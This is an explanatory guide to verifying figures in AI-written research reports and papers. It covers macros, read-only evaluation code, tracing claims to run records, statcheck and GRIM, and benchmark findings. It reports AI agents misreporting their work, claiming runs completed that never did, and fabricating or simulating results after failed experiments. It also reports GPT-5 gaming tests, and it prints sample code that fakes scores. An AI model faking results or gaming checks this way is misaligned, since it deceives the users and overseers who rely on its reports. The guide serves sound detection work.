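Scientific papers often use LaTeX, a typesetting system that offers *macros* for the same purpose. A macro is a short command that LaTeX replaces with stored text. A script can read the results file and write this definition:

```
\newcommand{\FilteredTestAccuracy}{84.3\%}
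```

The assistant then types `\FilteredTestAccuracy` wherever the number belongs. If someone repeats the experiment, the script writes a new definition and the number updates everywhere it appears in the paper.

The figure is right only if the script connects the macro to the right key. Suppose the script contains the second of these lines instead of the first:

```
FilteredTestAccuracy = summary["filtered_mean_test_accuracy"]   # 84.3%
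FilteredTestAccuracy = filtered_seed2["validation_accuracy"]    # 87.1%
```

The finished paper would then give a mean test accuracy of 87.1%. That number was copied correctly from the records, but it is the validation accuracy of a single run. The macro would repeat the error in the abstract, the results and the conclusion, and a reader might take their agreement as a sign that the number is right. But a reader only has to check one line of code, and fixing it corrects every mention.

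Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values from result files and expect that this would remove most of the wrong-source errors they found. They inferred this from the kinds of errors and did not test the change. Agents in their benchmark already used macros frequently for computed values, so macros were not enough to prevent such errors.

The program also needs a rule for missing values, because a reader may not notice if it fills a gap with a zero. In data-to-paper, the model must write "[unknown]" for any number it cannot find, and the program abandons the research cycle when this marker appears. Data-to-paper also requires a link for every number in the results section and checks that the link matches the value's label.

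*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter system. It keeps a registry of every value that the runs produced, which the writing agent can read but not change, and gives the agent tables already filled in from the registry. After the agent writes the paper, a program compares each number with the registry entries for the same experimental condition. If an unmatched number is in the abstract or results, the program rejects the paper; elsewhere, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder. These controls do not depend on the agent following instructions, whereas in Jr. AI Scientist, instructions not to invent results failed.

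None of this keeps the words around the figures accurate. If a repeated experiment lowered the filtered mean to 83.1%, the program would update the number but leave the words "Filtering improved accuracy to" unchanged. Templates also take time to set up, so they are probably not worth using for a two-line chat message, but they are worth using for a paper or a report that someone will update repeatedly.

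### Evaluation code that the assistant cannot change

Copying a result correctly is little use if the assistant can change how the program calculates accuracy. Keeping the tests and evaluation code in Git lets a reader see every saved change, but an assistant with permission to save new versions can still save an altered test. The evaluation code therefore also needs to be somewhere the assistant cannot write, such as a read-only folder or a separate computer.

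In the photograph experiment, the assistant's program could save its predicted label for each test photograph. A separate evaluation program that has the correct labels would then calculate the accuracy and write it to the run record. The assistant would not need access to the correct labels, and without access it could not use them in training.

AutoResearchClaw similarly runs experiments in an isolated environment where only a read-only evaluation program can report metrics. It also cuts off network access during the experiment so that the code cannot download precomputed results. Jr. AI Scientist instead lets its coding agent change any file in its working folder but not run Python, so the system has to run the experiments. This makes it harder for the agent to present results from an experiment that never ran, but it would not stop the agent from changing evaluation code in the same folder.

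The run record should also include the version of the evaluation code, which Yin and colleagues treat as part of the result. Suppose someone fixed a bug in the accuracy calculation after the three baseline runs but before the three filtered runs. Each record would accurately describe its own run, but comparing the baseline runs with the filtered runs would be unfair.

With read-only access, the assistant can't fix a test that is wrong and has to wait for a person to do it. It can also still cheat by reading a test and tailoring its program to it, as GPT-5 sometimes did in ImpossibleBench. Since hiding every test also made the assistants worse at ordinary tasks, a user may prefer to let the assistant see some tests and keep others hidden for the final evaluation.

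### A source for every figure and a list of every run

When the work is finished, the user should ask for a table that gives the file and key behind each figure in the summary:

| Figure in the summary | File | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Mean test accuracy with filtering, 84.3% | `summary.json` | `filtered_mean_test_accuracy` |
| Mean test accuracy without filtering, 83.4% | `summary.json` | `baseline_mean_test_accuracy` |
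| Gain of 0.9 percentage points | `summary.json` | `test_accuracy_gain_percentage_points` |
| Photographs removed, 6.2% | None | Calculated while writing |

The last row may be the most useful, because it shows which figure needs more work. The request should make clear that "none" is an acceptable answer, since an assistant that has to fill every cell may invent a source.

The assistant can also make mistakes in this table, but a reader can check each row by opening one file and looking for one key, which is much quicker than searching every log for a number. If a program inserted the figures, a script can produce the table from the same mappings the program used. A reader could then easily spot the faulty macro, because its row would show "mean test accuracy" beside `filtered_seed2` and `validation_accuracy`.

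Some evidence suggests that visible sources save time. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) compared ordinary text with text whose values carried references to the data fields they came from. With the references, participants took an average of 1.98 minutes to decide whether a text was correct, about a fifth less than the 2.50 minutes they took without them. They also found the task easier. The faster checking does not mean that the text contained fewer errors.

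The table can become very long for a full paper. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their automatic checker contained 14,577 numerical claims, about 147 each. Yin and colleagues suggest keeping brief identifiers for most files and detailed links only for selected claims. A user could ask for the full table when a script can produce it, and otherwise for a table of only the figures that affect a decision.

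The user should also ask for a list of all runs, including failed runs and runs the summary does not mention. A summary can describe three runs accurately and still mislead if the assistant ran ten and chose the best three. The list should come from the run records, not from the assistant's memory of the session. If the launching script numbers the runs consecutively, a reader can also notice a missing record, such as run 7 in a list that goes from run 6 to run 8, and ask for an explanation.

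### From literate programming to claim-aware traces

Linking documents to the code behind them is a much older idea than AI assistants. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Donald Knuth proposed *literate programming*, in which an author writes a program and its explanation as a single document. Sweave brought this to statistics in the early 2000s. It runs R code placed inside a LaTeX document and inserts the output. A later R package, knitr, does the same for more kinds of documents. With either program, an author who corrects the data and rebuilds the document also updates the results in it.

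Data-to-paper applied a similar idea to papers written by a language model. A reader can click on a number in the text and follow links to the table it came from, then to the output file, and finally to the lines of code that produced the file.

These tools connect a number with its calculation, but they do not record whether anyone has checked the claim a sentence makes about that number. Yin and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory propose *claim-aware traces* to record this. A trace is a log of what an agent produced and how each item came from earlier ones. In a claim-aware trace, each claim in a draft gets its own entry, which links it to the evidence and can include the exact location and value. A human or automatic checker then adds a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "needs human review".

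In one example, a draft contains the figure 87.4, but the metrics for run 7 contain 84.7. The trace would hold the claim, the location of the evidence, both values and the version of the checker that found the mismatch. Nobody can overwrite an entry, so if the agent corrects the claim, the correction becomes a new entry. The trace also keeps results that the agent discarded. Every claim in the final paper must have a link to evidence, a failed check, or a label marking it as unsupported.

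This is still a proposal. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that full adoption may not be feasible soon, and that researchers in each field would have to decide how much detail to record. They also say that traces make fabrication easier to investigate but do not prevent it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who built a checker, note that Yin and colleagues describe one without implementing or evaluating it.

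### How much these measures reduce misreporting

No study described here is a controlled trial of how much each of these preparations reduces misreporting. Yin and colleagues suggest comparing how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims in papers with and without traces, but they have not done this. Ifargan and colleagues report error rates for data-to-paper, but only for papers produced by a version without the links.

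The closest test of a registry comes from AutoResearchClaw. Liu and colleagues ran the system on ten topics with and without its verification step, made three attempts at each topic, and kept the best paper. Without verification, five of the ten papers scored high enough for acceptance, but three of those five contained values that were not in any measurement record. With verification, three papers scored high enough, and a manual audit found no fabricated values. This is encouraging, but ten topics is a small sample and the developers were testing their own system. They also removed the whole verification step, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the registry and how much to the later check.

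*ScientistOne* (2026) reports a larger difference between complete systems. Its own system, which keeps links to evidence throughout the research, produced 12 papers whose scores all passed verification, while the pass rate for one competing system was 42%. But the systems differ in many other ways, so the links may explain only part of the gap.

Jha and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, though they varied the instructions rather than results files or macros. They asked two OpenAI models to write up small artificial datasets that lacked some of the requested findings. One set of instructions was ordinary, and the other told the model to use only numbers from the data and to mark anything missing with a placeholder.

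| Model | Instructions | Fabricated share of all numbers | Missing findings filled with a fabricated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | Data only, with placeholders | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 13% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | Data only, with placeholders | 4% | 0% |

These results, which Jha and colleagues call preliminary, suggest that a model invents less when it has an acceptable way to leave a gap. But the test counted a number as fabricated only if it neither matched a value in the data nor followed from the data by a simple calculation. It would therefore have missed real values attached to the wrong quantity, which made up about four in five of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found.

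## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A search of the run records will find a number even if the summary attributes it to the wrong run. To find such errors, a reader first works out which result each figure in the summary is supposed to be, then looks up that result in the records. This requires no special software, but the order of the steps matters.

### An invented summary

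Suppose an assistant tests a new method for training a program that sorts customer emails by topic. It plans three runs with the old method (the baseline) and three with the new one, and it measures accuracy on 500 test emails. The third run of the new method crashes before it reaches the test emails. The run records look like this:

| Run | Status | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| `baseline_seed1` | finished | 0.712 |
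| `baseline_seed2` | finished | 0.704 |
| `baseline_seed3` | finished | 0.720 |
| `new_seed1` | finished | 0.742 |
| `new_seed2` | finished | 0.728 |
| `new_seed3` | started | None |

The log for `new_seed3` ends with a validation accuracy of 0.761. No file contains any training times. The assistant writes:

```
All runs completed. The new method reached a test accuracy of 76.1%,
compared with 71.2% for the baseline, a gain of 4.9 percentage points
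(standard deviation 0.8). It also needed 41% less training time.
```

### Tracing its claims by hand

The reader first splits the summary into separate claims, because a single sentence can mix correct and incorrect figures. This summary contains five numerical claims and the statement that all runs completed. Only one of the four figures in its second sentence is correct.

Next, the reader writes down what each figure is supposed to describe, including the metric, model, data split, seeds and *aggregation* (whether the figure is a mean, a best result or a single run). For the 76.1%, the description would be "test accuracy of the new method, mean over three seeds". The summary does not mention a mean, but most people would assume one after reading that all runs completed. If two interpretations are plausible, the reader can check both or ask the assistant which it meant.

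It is best to do this before opening any files, because someone who starts by searching the folder for "0.761" will find it in a log of the new method and may stop there.

The reader then looks for the records, first checking that the runs exist. The list of expected runs should come from the original plan, because an assistant's own check can repeat a mistake in its experiment. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Claude Fable 5 that planned to test four variants of a method at two settings each. Its launch script included these variants at only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run was complete, but the program took its list of runs from the launch script. It reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

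In the email example, only five of the six planned runs finished, so "all runs completed" is false. The 76.1% is also doubtful, because the new method cannot have a mean test accuracy over three seeds.

After finding the right record, the reader checks each part of the claim's description against it. The 76.1% matches the logged 0.761 and belongs to the new method. But it is a validation accuracy from a single run that crashed, so the claim has the wrong source. The two finished runs have a mean test accuracy of (0.742 + 0.728) / 2 = 0.735, or 73.5%.

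The 71.2% is more confusing because it is both the test accuracy of the first baseline run and the mean of all three, since (0.712 + 0.704 + 0.720) / 3 = 0.712. A reader who searched for the number and found only `baseline_seed1` might wrongly accuse the assistant of reporting one run as an average. The assistant may have copied the first run's score and been right by luck, which we can't determine from the files, but the claim is traceable either way because the records support the value for the quantity described.

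The 0.8 in the summary is the baseline's standard deviation, which the reader can check from the individual runs. The baseline accuracies differ from their mean by 0, −0.8 and +0.8 percentage points. The squares of these differences add up to 1.28, dividing by one less than the number of runs gives 0.64, and the square root is 0.8. The summary puts this figure after the new method's result and the gain, where a reader would not take it for the baseline's. The same calculation for the new method's two finished runs gives 1.0, although two runs are too few for a reliable estimate of variation.

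The reader has to recalculate figures that the assistant derived from others. The gain of 4.9 points is a correct subtraction, 76.1 − 71.2, but the 76.1 is wrong, and checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal this. The correct figure is 73.5, which makes the gain 73.5 − 71.2 = 2.3 points.

Checking the 41% would require training times for both methods, and the records contain none, so this claim is not found. The reader can look in the transcript, in case the program printed the times to the screen. If it did, the reader should check whether the assistant included the crashed run in its calculation, because that run stopped early and would make the new method look faster than it is.

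The last step is to label each claim and write down what should replace it:

| Claim | Label | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| All runs completed | Contradicted by the records | Five of six runs finished |
| New method, 76.1% | Wrong source | 73.5%, mean of two finished runs |
| Baseline, 71.2% | Traceable | None needed |
| Gain of 4.9 points | Wrong source, through the 76.1% | 2.3 points |
| Standard deviation of 0.8 | Wrong source | 0.8 for the baseline, 1.0 for the new method |
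| 41% less training time | Not found | Leave out, or measure it |

According to the logs, the new method had a mean test accuracy of 73.5% over two finished runs, compared with 71.2% for the baseline over three. This gain of 2.3 percentage points is less than half the gain reported in the summary.

No file in the example contains the baseline mean or the 2.3-point gain. Under the procedure, such figures count as traceable if the reader can recalculate them from the right records. Alfaqeeh and colleagues were stricter in their study of AI-written papers, accepting a number only if a result file contained the value itself. Either rule works, but the reader should choose one before starting.

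Tracing every number takes far longer for a paper that reports more than a hundred. A sensible compromise is to trace every number that affects a decision, plus a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because an assistant may be more careful with its main results than with the others. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect this of Claude Opus 5.5, based on results from an automatic checker, though they call it a hypothesis.

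### Tests that need only the text

Some readers have a paper but no run records. Psychologists have long had the same problem with human-written papers, and they have developed two tests for numbers that cannot all be true.

The first is *statcheck*, a program that checks *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Researchers commonly call a result "significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Psychology papers usually report the p-value with a test statistic, which compares the size of the difference with the variation in the data, and the *degrees of freedom*, which depend on the amount of data. For a given test, the test statistic and degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so a program can recalculate it.

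In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe how statcheck checks reported p-values. It converts an article to plain text, finds results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one. It marks any mismatch as an inconsistency, and as a gross inconsistency if the mismatch also changes whether the result is significant.

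Statcheck allows for rounding. Suppose an article reports "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05", where *t* is the test statistic and 28 the degrees of freedom. The recalculated p-value is .055, so the reported one looks wrong. But the author may have rounded *t* down from 2.05, which would give a p-value of .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

In the email example, a standard *t*-test comparing the two finished runs of the new method with the three baseline runs gives *t*(3) = 2.90 and *p* = .062. If the assistant had written "*t*(3) = 2.90, *p* = .03", statcheck would have marked a gross inconsistency. The .03 is the *p*-value of a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. Statcheck accepts such a value if a phrase like "one-sided" appears anywhere in the article.

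Now suppose the assistant had treated the crashed run's 0.761, a validation score, as a third test score. The same test would give *t*(4) = 2.98 and *p* = .041, a significant result only because of that mistake. Statcheck can detect a miscalculated or mistyped p-value, but it would find nothing wrong here because these numbers agree with each other.

Among 16,695 psychology articles with results that statcheck could read, Nuijten and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in 49.6% and at least one gross inconsistency in 12.9%. Gross inconsistencies were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). One explanation they suggest is that researchers do not double-check results they expected. Another is that journals may be more likely to publish errors that produce a significant result.

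A statcheck warning is a reason to look more closely, but it may be a false alarm. The program can wrongly mark a p-value that the author correctly adjusted for multiple tests. In *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, the researchers therefore checked every marked error by hand for such adjustments, one-sided tests and text that statcheck misread, such as a comma used as a decimal point. Even a real inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. If an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic, the p-value next to it may still be correct.

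The program also misses many results. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual search of 49 articles, it had detected only 67.5% of the results, mostly because the rest were in tables or had extra numbers in the middle. It may find nothing to check in AI-written summaries of machine-learning experiments. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, examined seven AI-written papers and found no p-values in their results.

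The second test is more useful for accuracy figures. Brown and Heathers published it in 2017 in *The GRIM Test*, where GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If 19 people each give a whole-number rating, the ratings add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 19. A total of 65 gives a mean of 3.42 and 66 gives 3.47, so a reported mean of 3.45 is impossible. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

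Accuracy can take only certain values, because the program sorts each email either correctly or incorrectly. With 500 test emails, 380 correct answers give an accuracy of 76.0% and 381 give 76.2%, so a reported 76.1% cannot be the test accuracy of a single run.

The reported 76.1% could, however, be the mean of three runs. Three runs on 500 emails produce 1,500 answers, and 1,141 correct ones give 76.07%, which rounds to 76.1%. A reader who believed that all runs had completed would take the figure for such a mean and could not reject it with GRIM. Once the runs together cover 1,000 items or more, every accuracy reported to one decimal place is possible, so the test cannot reject any of them.

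GRIM also depends on assumptions that a reader may not be able to confirm. According to *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, the individual observations must be whole numbers and the reader must know how many there were. Suppose the evaluation program skipped three unreadable emails. Then 378 correct answers out of 497 would give 76.1%, and a reader who assumed 500 emails would wrongly reject that score as impossible. Partial credit for nearly correct answers would cause the same problem.

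### How often AI-written papers fail an integrity check

Beel and colleagues provided early evidence that AI-written papers contain wrong numbers. They tested the AI Scientist with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. The system, made by the Tokyo start-up Sakana, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. Of twelve experiments, five failed because of coding errors. The other seven each led to a paper, and four of those papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers.

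In one experiment, the AI Scientist was supposed to compare several settings of a method that estimates a model's performance with less computation than the standard method. It left the setting fixed at 2 and did not rerun the standard method for comparison. The lower-computation method then appeared to outperform the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. The AI Scientist's own reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers but did not detect any of the most serious problems.

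This small test used one dataset and a model from 2024. Beel and colleagues do not say how many of the wrong numbers appeared elsewhere in the system's files. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues released a much larger benchmark that uses recent models. They asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 studies, producing 135 papers. The agents had the original paper with its code and data, could use the internet, and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and asked it to review its own submission, for up to five rounds.

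An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared each paper with the agent's code and logs. To pass the integrity check, a paper had to meet every criterion on a list that the scientists had reviewed. One criterion was that the paper's numbers trace to the logs. The agents knew the requirements in advance, but 114 of the 135 papers failed. Eleven of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers passed, as did 6 of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 4 of Claude Opus 5.5's. None of the papers from the other six agents, three older Claude models and three open-weight models, passed.

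A paper could fail by missing a single criterion, so the count of 114 failures may overstate how poor the papers were. Lee and colleagues also calculated how many papers met at least 90% of the criteria. By this standard, 13 papers by GPT-6 Astra would pass, along with 9 each by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, leaving 104 failures. The other six agents would still have no passing papers, so the strict rule does not explain their results.

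The judge found that 90 of the 114 failing papers did not match their code. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some work. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results.

These counts depend on the judge, and the evidence for its reliability is mixed. It graded every paper four times, and in a sample of 52 papers, all four gradings agreed on whether the paper passed the integrity check 86.5% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the scientists' opinions, and the two agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists answered questions about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality. Nobody asked them to trace numbers to the logs, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable on the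 integrity check. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with a second judge, that judge passed 12 of them, while the first had passed 6. The failure rate is clearly high for most of these agents, but the exact rate would probably differ with another judge.

Lee and colleagues read the transcripts of 64 submissions to find out why the agents did so badly. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work, as in the "41/41" runs. This is a good reason for readers to trace the numbers themselves rather than ask the assistant whether they are right.

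### Which criteria the papers fail

A failed integrity check could mean anything from a wrong number of training steps to faked data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore reanalysed the judge's verdicts on individual criteria. There were 2,376 such verdicts, and 469 of them were failures. The table gives the failure rate for each kind of criterion:

| What the criterion requires | Failed |
|---|---|
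| The paper matches the code | 52% |
| Reported numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% |
| The paper discloses what the agent kept fixed | 32% |
| The agent followed the method it stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent ran are true | 26% |
| The paper treats the baseline honestly | 8% |
| The agent did not report results selectively | 5% |
| The results contain no hard-coded values | 1% |
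| The agent did not use external code | 1% |

In a typical failure, the paper describes an "identical schedule" for all conditions when the recorded schedules differ, or describes a model term that the final simulation never uses.

The low rates at the bottom of the table may partly reflect what the judge could see. A hard-coded value is visible in the code, so a rate of 1% is fairly reassuring, at least for obvious cases. Selective reporting is harder to detect, because the judge would have little evidence of it if an agent deleted the records of its unsuccessful runs. The 38% is how often the number criteria failed. The judge applied only two or three of these criteria to each paper, so the share of wrong numbers in a paper could be much higher or lower.

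Agents differed widely in how often they failed the criteria that compare the paper with the code. GPT-6 Astra never failed them, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16%, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the other six agents failed between 56% and 84%. Readers can therefore learn very little from an overall average about the particular assistant they are using.

A long job does not seem to be a strong reason in itself to distrust a report. Papers that passed the integrity check did come from shorter runs, with a median length of 2.3 hours, compared with 9.2 hours for those that failed. But the agents that took longest were also among the weakest, and the relationship disappeared after Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for the agent and the task. Lee and colleagues also found almost no relationship when they compared papers by the same agent. With only 15 papers per agent, neither analysis can rule out a modest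 effect.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

The judge's verdicts do not show where the unsupported numbers came from. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and traced them by hand. For each number, the person doing the labelling saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches from the agent's result files, and could open other files as well. They discarded 45 numbers that were settings or had been extracted by mistake. This left 211 result claims:

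| Label | Claims |
|---|---|
| Traceable | 158 |
| Wrong source | 47 |
| Not found | 6 |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included many numbers that their automatic checker had already confirmed, so their sample contains more traceable claims than a random one would. The one-quarter share of unsupported claims in the sample therefore can't be generalized to AI-written papers. The sources of the 53 unsupported claims are more informative. Of these claims, 47 (89%) had a wrong source, a share the researchers estimate at 81% after adjusting for their sampling method.

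Several kinds of mix-up came up repeatedly. Some agents reported a standard deviation as if it were a mean, or credited the new method with the baseline's result. The table gives examples of four others:

| Kind of mix-up | In the paper | In the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aggregation | A mean error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a version that used raw input | 0.1437, for a version that used a learned encoder |
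| Unrelated line | A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost of a quantum computation | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| Setting instead of result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | 0.1000, a value in a configuration file |

A reader can catch the first two by comparing the aggregation and the model as well as the value. The last two show that a matching value proves little. The value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in that agent's files, but none of those entries was the result the paper described.

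Of the six claims labelled "not found", some were values quoted from earlier research, others seemed to be figures the agent had calculated while writing, and a few had no plausible source.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents usually do the work, record the results and then report some of them in the wrong place. This is plausible, but the 81% is weaker evidence for it than it appears. These agents saved so many numbers that an invented one would often match something by chance and be labelled "wrong source". When the researchers tested their checker, they made 1,351 reported numbers slightly wrong, for example by changing 0.4583 to 0.4590, and about 88% of the altered numbers still matched an entry somewhere in the files.

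Some of the 47 claims could therefore be inventions that happened to match. The agent that reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method almost certainly took the number from the wrong run. But if a number's only match in the logs is a step that took 1.57 seconds, coincidence is at least as likely as misattribution. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few of the matches were with unrelated lines like this one. Misattribution is probably still the more common error, but its true share could be somewhat lower than 81%.

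The result may also not carry over to other kinds of work. All 15 tasks were in computational and physical sciences, and the benchmark kept every file that the agents wrote. Someone who receives a summary with only some of the logs would probably find more numbers with no source, even if the assistant behaved the same way. The study also covered only figures with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. This left out most whole numbers, so the study doesn't show how often agents misstate the number of runs or seeds.

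The labels are not perfectly reliable. Two members of the research team independently labelled 48 of the claims and agreed on 45, but that figure includes four labels that the first person changed after a review showed that they broke the written rules. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, 5 changed, all to "wrong source", so the count of traceable claims may be slightly too high. For a figure that matters, it makes sense to write down the rules first and have a second person trace it without seeing the first person's answer.

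## Checking that a logged number was really measured

A number can be traceable even though no experiment produced it. Run records contain whatever the program wrote to them, and the assistant often wrote the program. In the email example, an honest evaluation program has the classifier sort the 500 test emails and counts how many topics it gets right:

```
predictions = model.predict(test_emails)
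correct = sum(p == t for p, t in zip(predictions, true_topics))
save_result("test_accuracy", correct / len(true_topics))
```

This program saves a score without using the classifier or the emails:

```
score = 0.74 + random.gauss(0, 0.01)
save_result("test_accuracy", round(score, 3))
```

Its author chose 0.74, and `random.gauss` adds a little noise so that scores vary slightly between runs, as real scores would. Either program could save 0.742 for `new_seed1`, and a reader who compared the summary with the records would find that they match.

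*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. One reported a success rate of 85.5% ± 4.5 for its method, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. But its evaluation script simulated the results with a random-number generator, starting from a fixed rate of 0.85. The other claimed an improvement on real data, but its code contained a typed-in list of scores for the new method (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65).

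Some false scores come from a genuine calculation. The program may measure accuracy on mock data, which are artificial examples used in place of the real emails. Or it may use the real emails but change the test, for example by accepting an answer if the right topic is among the classifier's top three guesses.

### Failed runs and filler results

Invented scores often appear after an experiment has failed. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 machine-learning research tasks from conference workshops and tested how well Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran the experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthesized or placeholder data.

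The execution logs showed that an experiment typically stopped because of an error or missing software, and the assistant then generated simulated results to fill the gap, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate results. NDTV reports a similar finding from a study of AI Scientist v2 and a second research agent, which made up results when experiments did not go as expected.

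Ten hand-picked tasks and a model from early 2025 are not enough to estimate how often current assistants do this. But if a transcript shows an error message followed soon afterwards by a complete set of results, that is a good reason to inspect the code.

Sometimes the numbers alone are suspicious. Chen, Xiong and colleagues also asked ten experts to review papers written by AI agents. One expert pointed out that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, not the reported 0.65. An LLM judge that could read the code and logs found more cases than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers.

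### Inspecting the evaluation code

The six checks below start with reading the code and end with running it. A reader should work on a copy of the project, because some of the checks change or delete files.

**Follow the metric back to its calculation.** The reader starts with the key in the run record, here `test_accuracy`, and finds the line that saves it. From there, the reader works backwards until the trail reaches the classifier's predictions and the correct answers. In the dishonest program above, the trail ends at 0.74. A harder case looks like this:

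```
try:
    score = evaluate(model, test_emails)
except Exception:
    score = 0.74
```

The program tries to run a real evaluation, but if anything goes wrong, it sets the score to 0.74 and continues without an error message. A reader who stopped at the `evaluate` line would think the score was measured. Checking the score for the run that the summary describes therefore requires finding out whether it came from that line or from the fallback.

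**Search for constants and simulated data.** The standard search program `grep` can list every suspicious line in a project's Python files:

```
grep -rnE "random|synthetic|mock|dummy|placeholder|simulat|0\.74" --include="*.py" .
```

Most matches will be harmless, since programs use random numbers to shuffle training data and a study may openly use simulated data. A match matters if the constant or random number ends up in the saved score. The search can miss a value that the program reads from a settings file.

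The GRIM test helps here too. For example, a single run on 500 emails cannot have an accuracy of 0.743, and about half of all invented three-decimal scores would also be impossible for a run of that size.

**Compare the evaluation code with its committed version.** If the project uses Git, two commands show what has changed:

```
git diff a41c0de -- evaluate.py tests/
git status --short
```

Here `a41c0de` is the last commit before the assistant started work. Comparing with the latest commit would miss any altered test that the assistant had already committed. The second command lists new files that Git does not yet track. The reader should also check any code that the evaluation program imports, since GPT-5 sometimes passed tests in ImpossibleBench by redefining "equals" without changing the test.

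The assistant may have made the change to fix a real bug. In that case, the reader should check that the baseline and the new method both used the fixed version.

The program should print the name and hash of the file it loaded and the number of emails it scored, so that a reader can confirm both the dataset and its size. If it scored 50 emails instead of 500, the accuracy may be genuine but does not support the claim. Reading a few emails in the file also helps, because mock emails are often easy to recognize.

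Mock data can make a useless method look good. For example, if the assistant generates emails whose first word always names the topic, a classifier that looks only at the first word will score well. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) calls this kind of fault circular validation and notes that such faults leave no sign in the final report, so a reader needs the logs and files to find them.

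**Change an input that should change the score.** The reader can shuffle the correct topics after training, just before the program counts the right answers:

```
random.shuffle(true_topics)
```

If the test set's topic labels are randomly shuffled and its ten topics are equally common, a measured accuracy will fall to about 10%, whatever the classifier predicts. If it stays near the logged 74%, the program is not comparing predictions with the shuffled labels.

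Moving the test file to another folder is even quicker. A sound program should then stop with an error. If it reports the same score as before, it may be using a hard-coded value or an old result. If it reports a new score, it has probably created mock data. Neither experiment will detect a program that measures a real accuracy on the wrong emails, so the dataset check comes first.

The reader can rerun a small case by deleting the earlier results from the copy, running the program on 20 emails and counting the correct answers by hand. If the decision is important, one full run is also worth repeating with its original seed. *rTaste* (2026), a study of research agents' judgment, uses a stricter version of this check, deleting the agent's results and rerunning its code on a new machine.

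A successful rerun is weak evidence on its own that a number was measured, because a program that invents its score would produce the same score every time with a fixed seed. A failed rerun does not prove much either. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, a system that audits agent-written papers by reading and running their code. Its audits were correct 70.83% of the time. When it could not confirm results by running the code, the cause was usually a broken evaluation program, missing data or an incomplete set of files.

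Readers outside a project often cannot make this check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% of the systems release their code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces. A reader who has only the code can find a suspicious constant, but will find it much harder to establish which run produced a particular number.

### FabScore

FabScore automates much of this inspection. It gives a coding agent a paper and its code, and the agent works in four stages:

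1. It extracts the numerical results and figure labels, treating each as a separate claim.
2. It reads the code and existing logs to look for support or contradictions.
3. It runs the code for claims that reading could not settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues used FabScore on 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers, with these results:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
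|---|---|---|
| Verified | Code or results support the claim | 50.0% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The code produces different values from the paper | 3.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | The agent could not reach a conclusion | 28.8% |

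The three fabrication verdicts add up to 21.2%. A claim with several faults gets the label for the one that occurs earliest in the experiment, in the order data, procedure, results.

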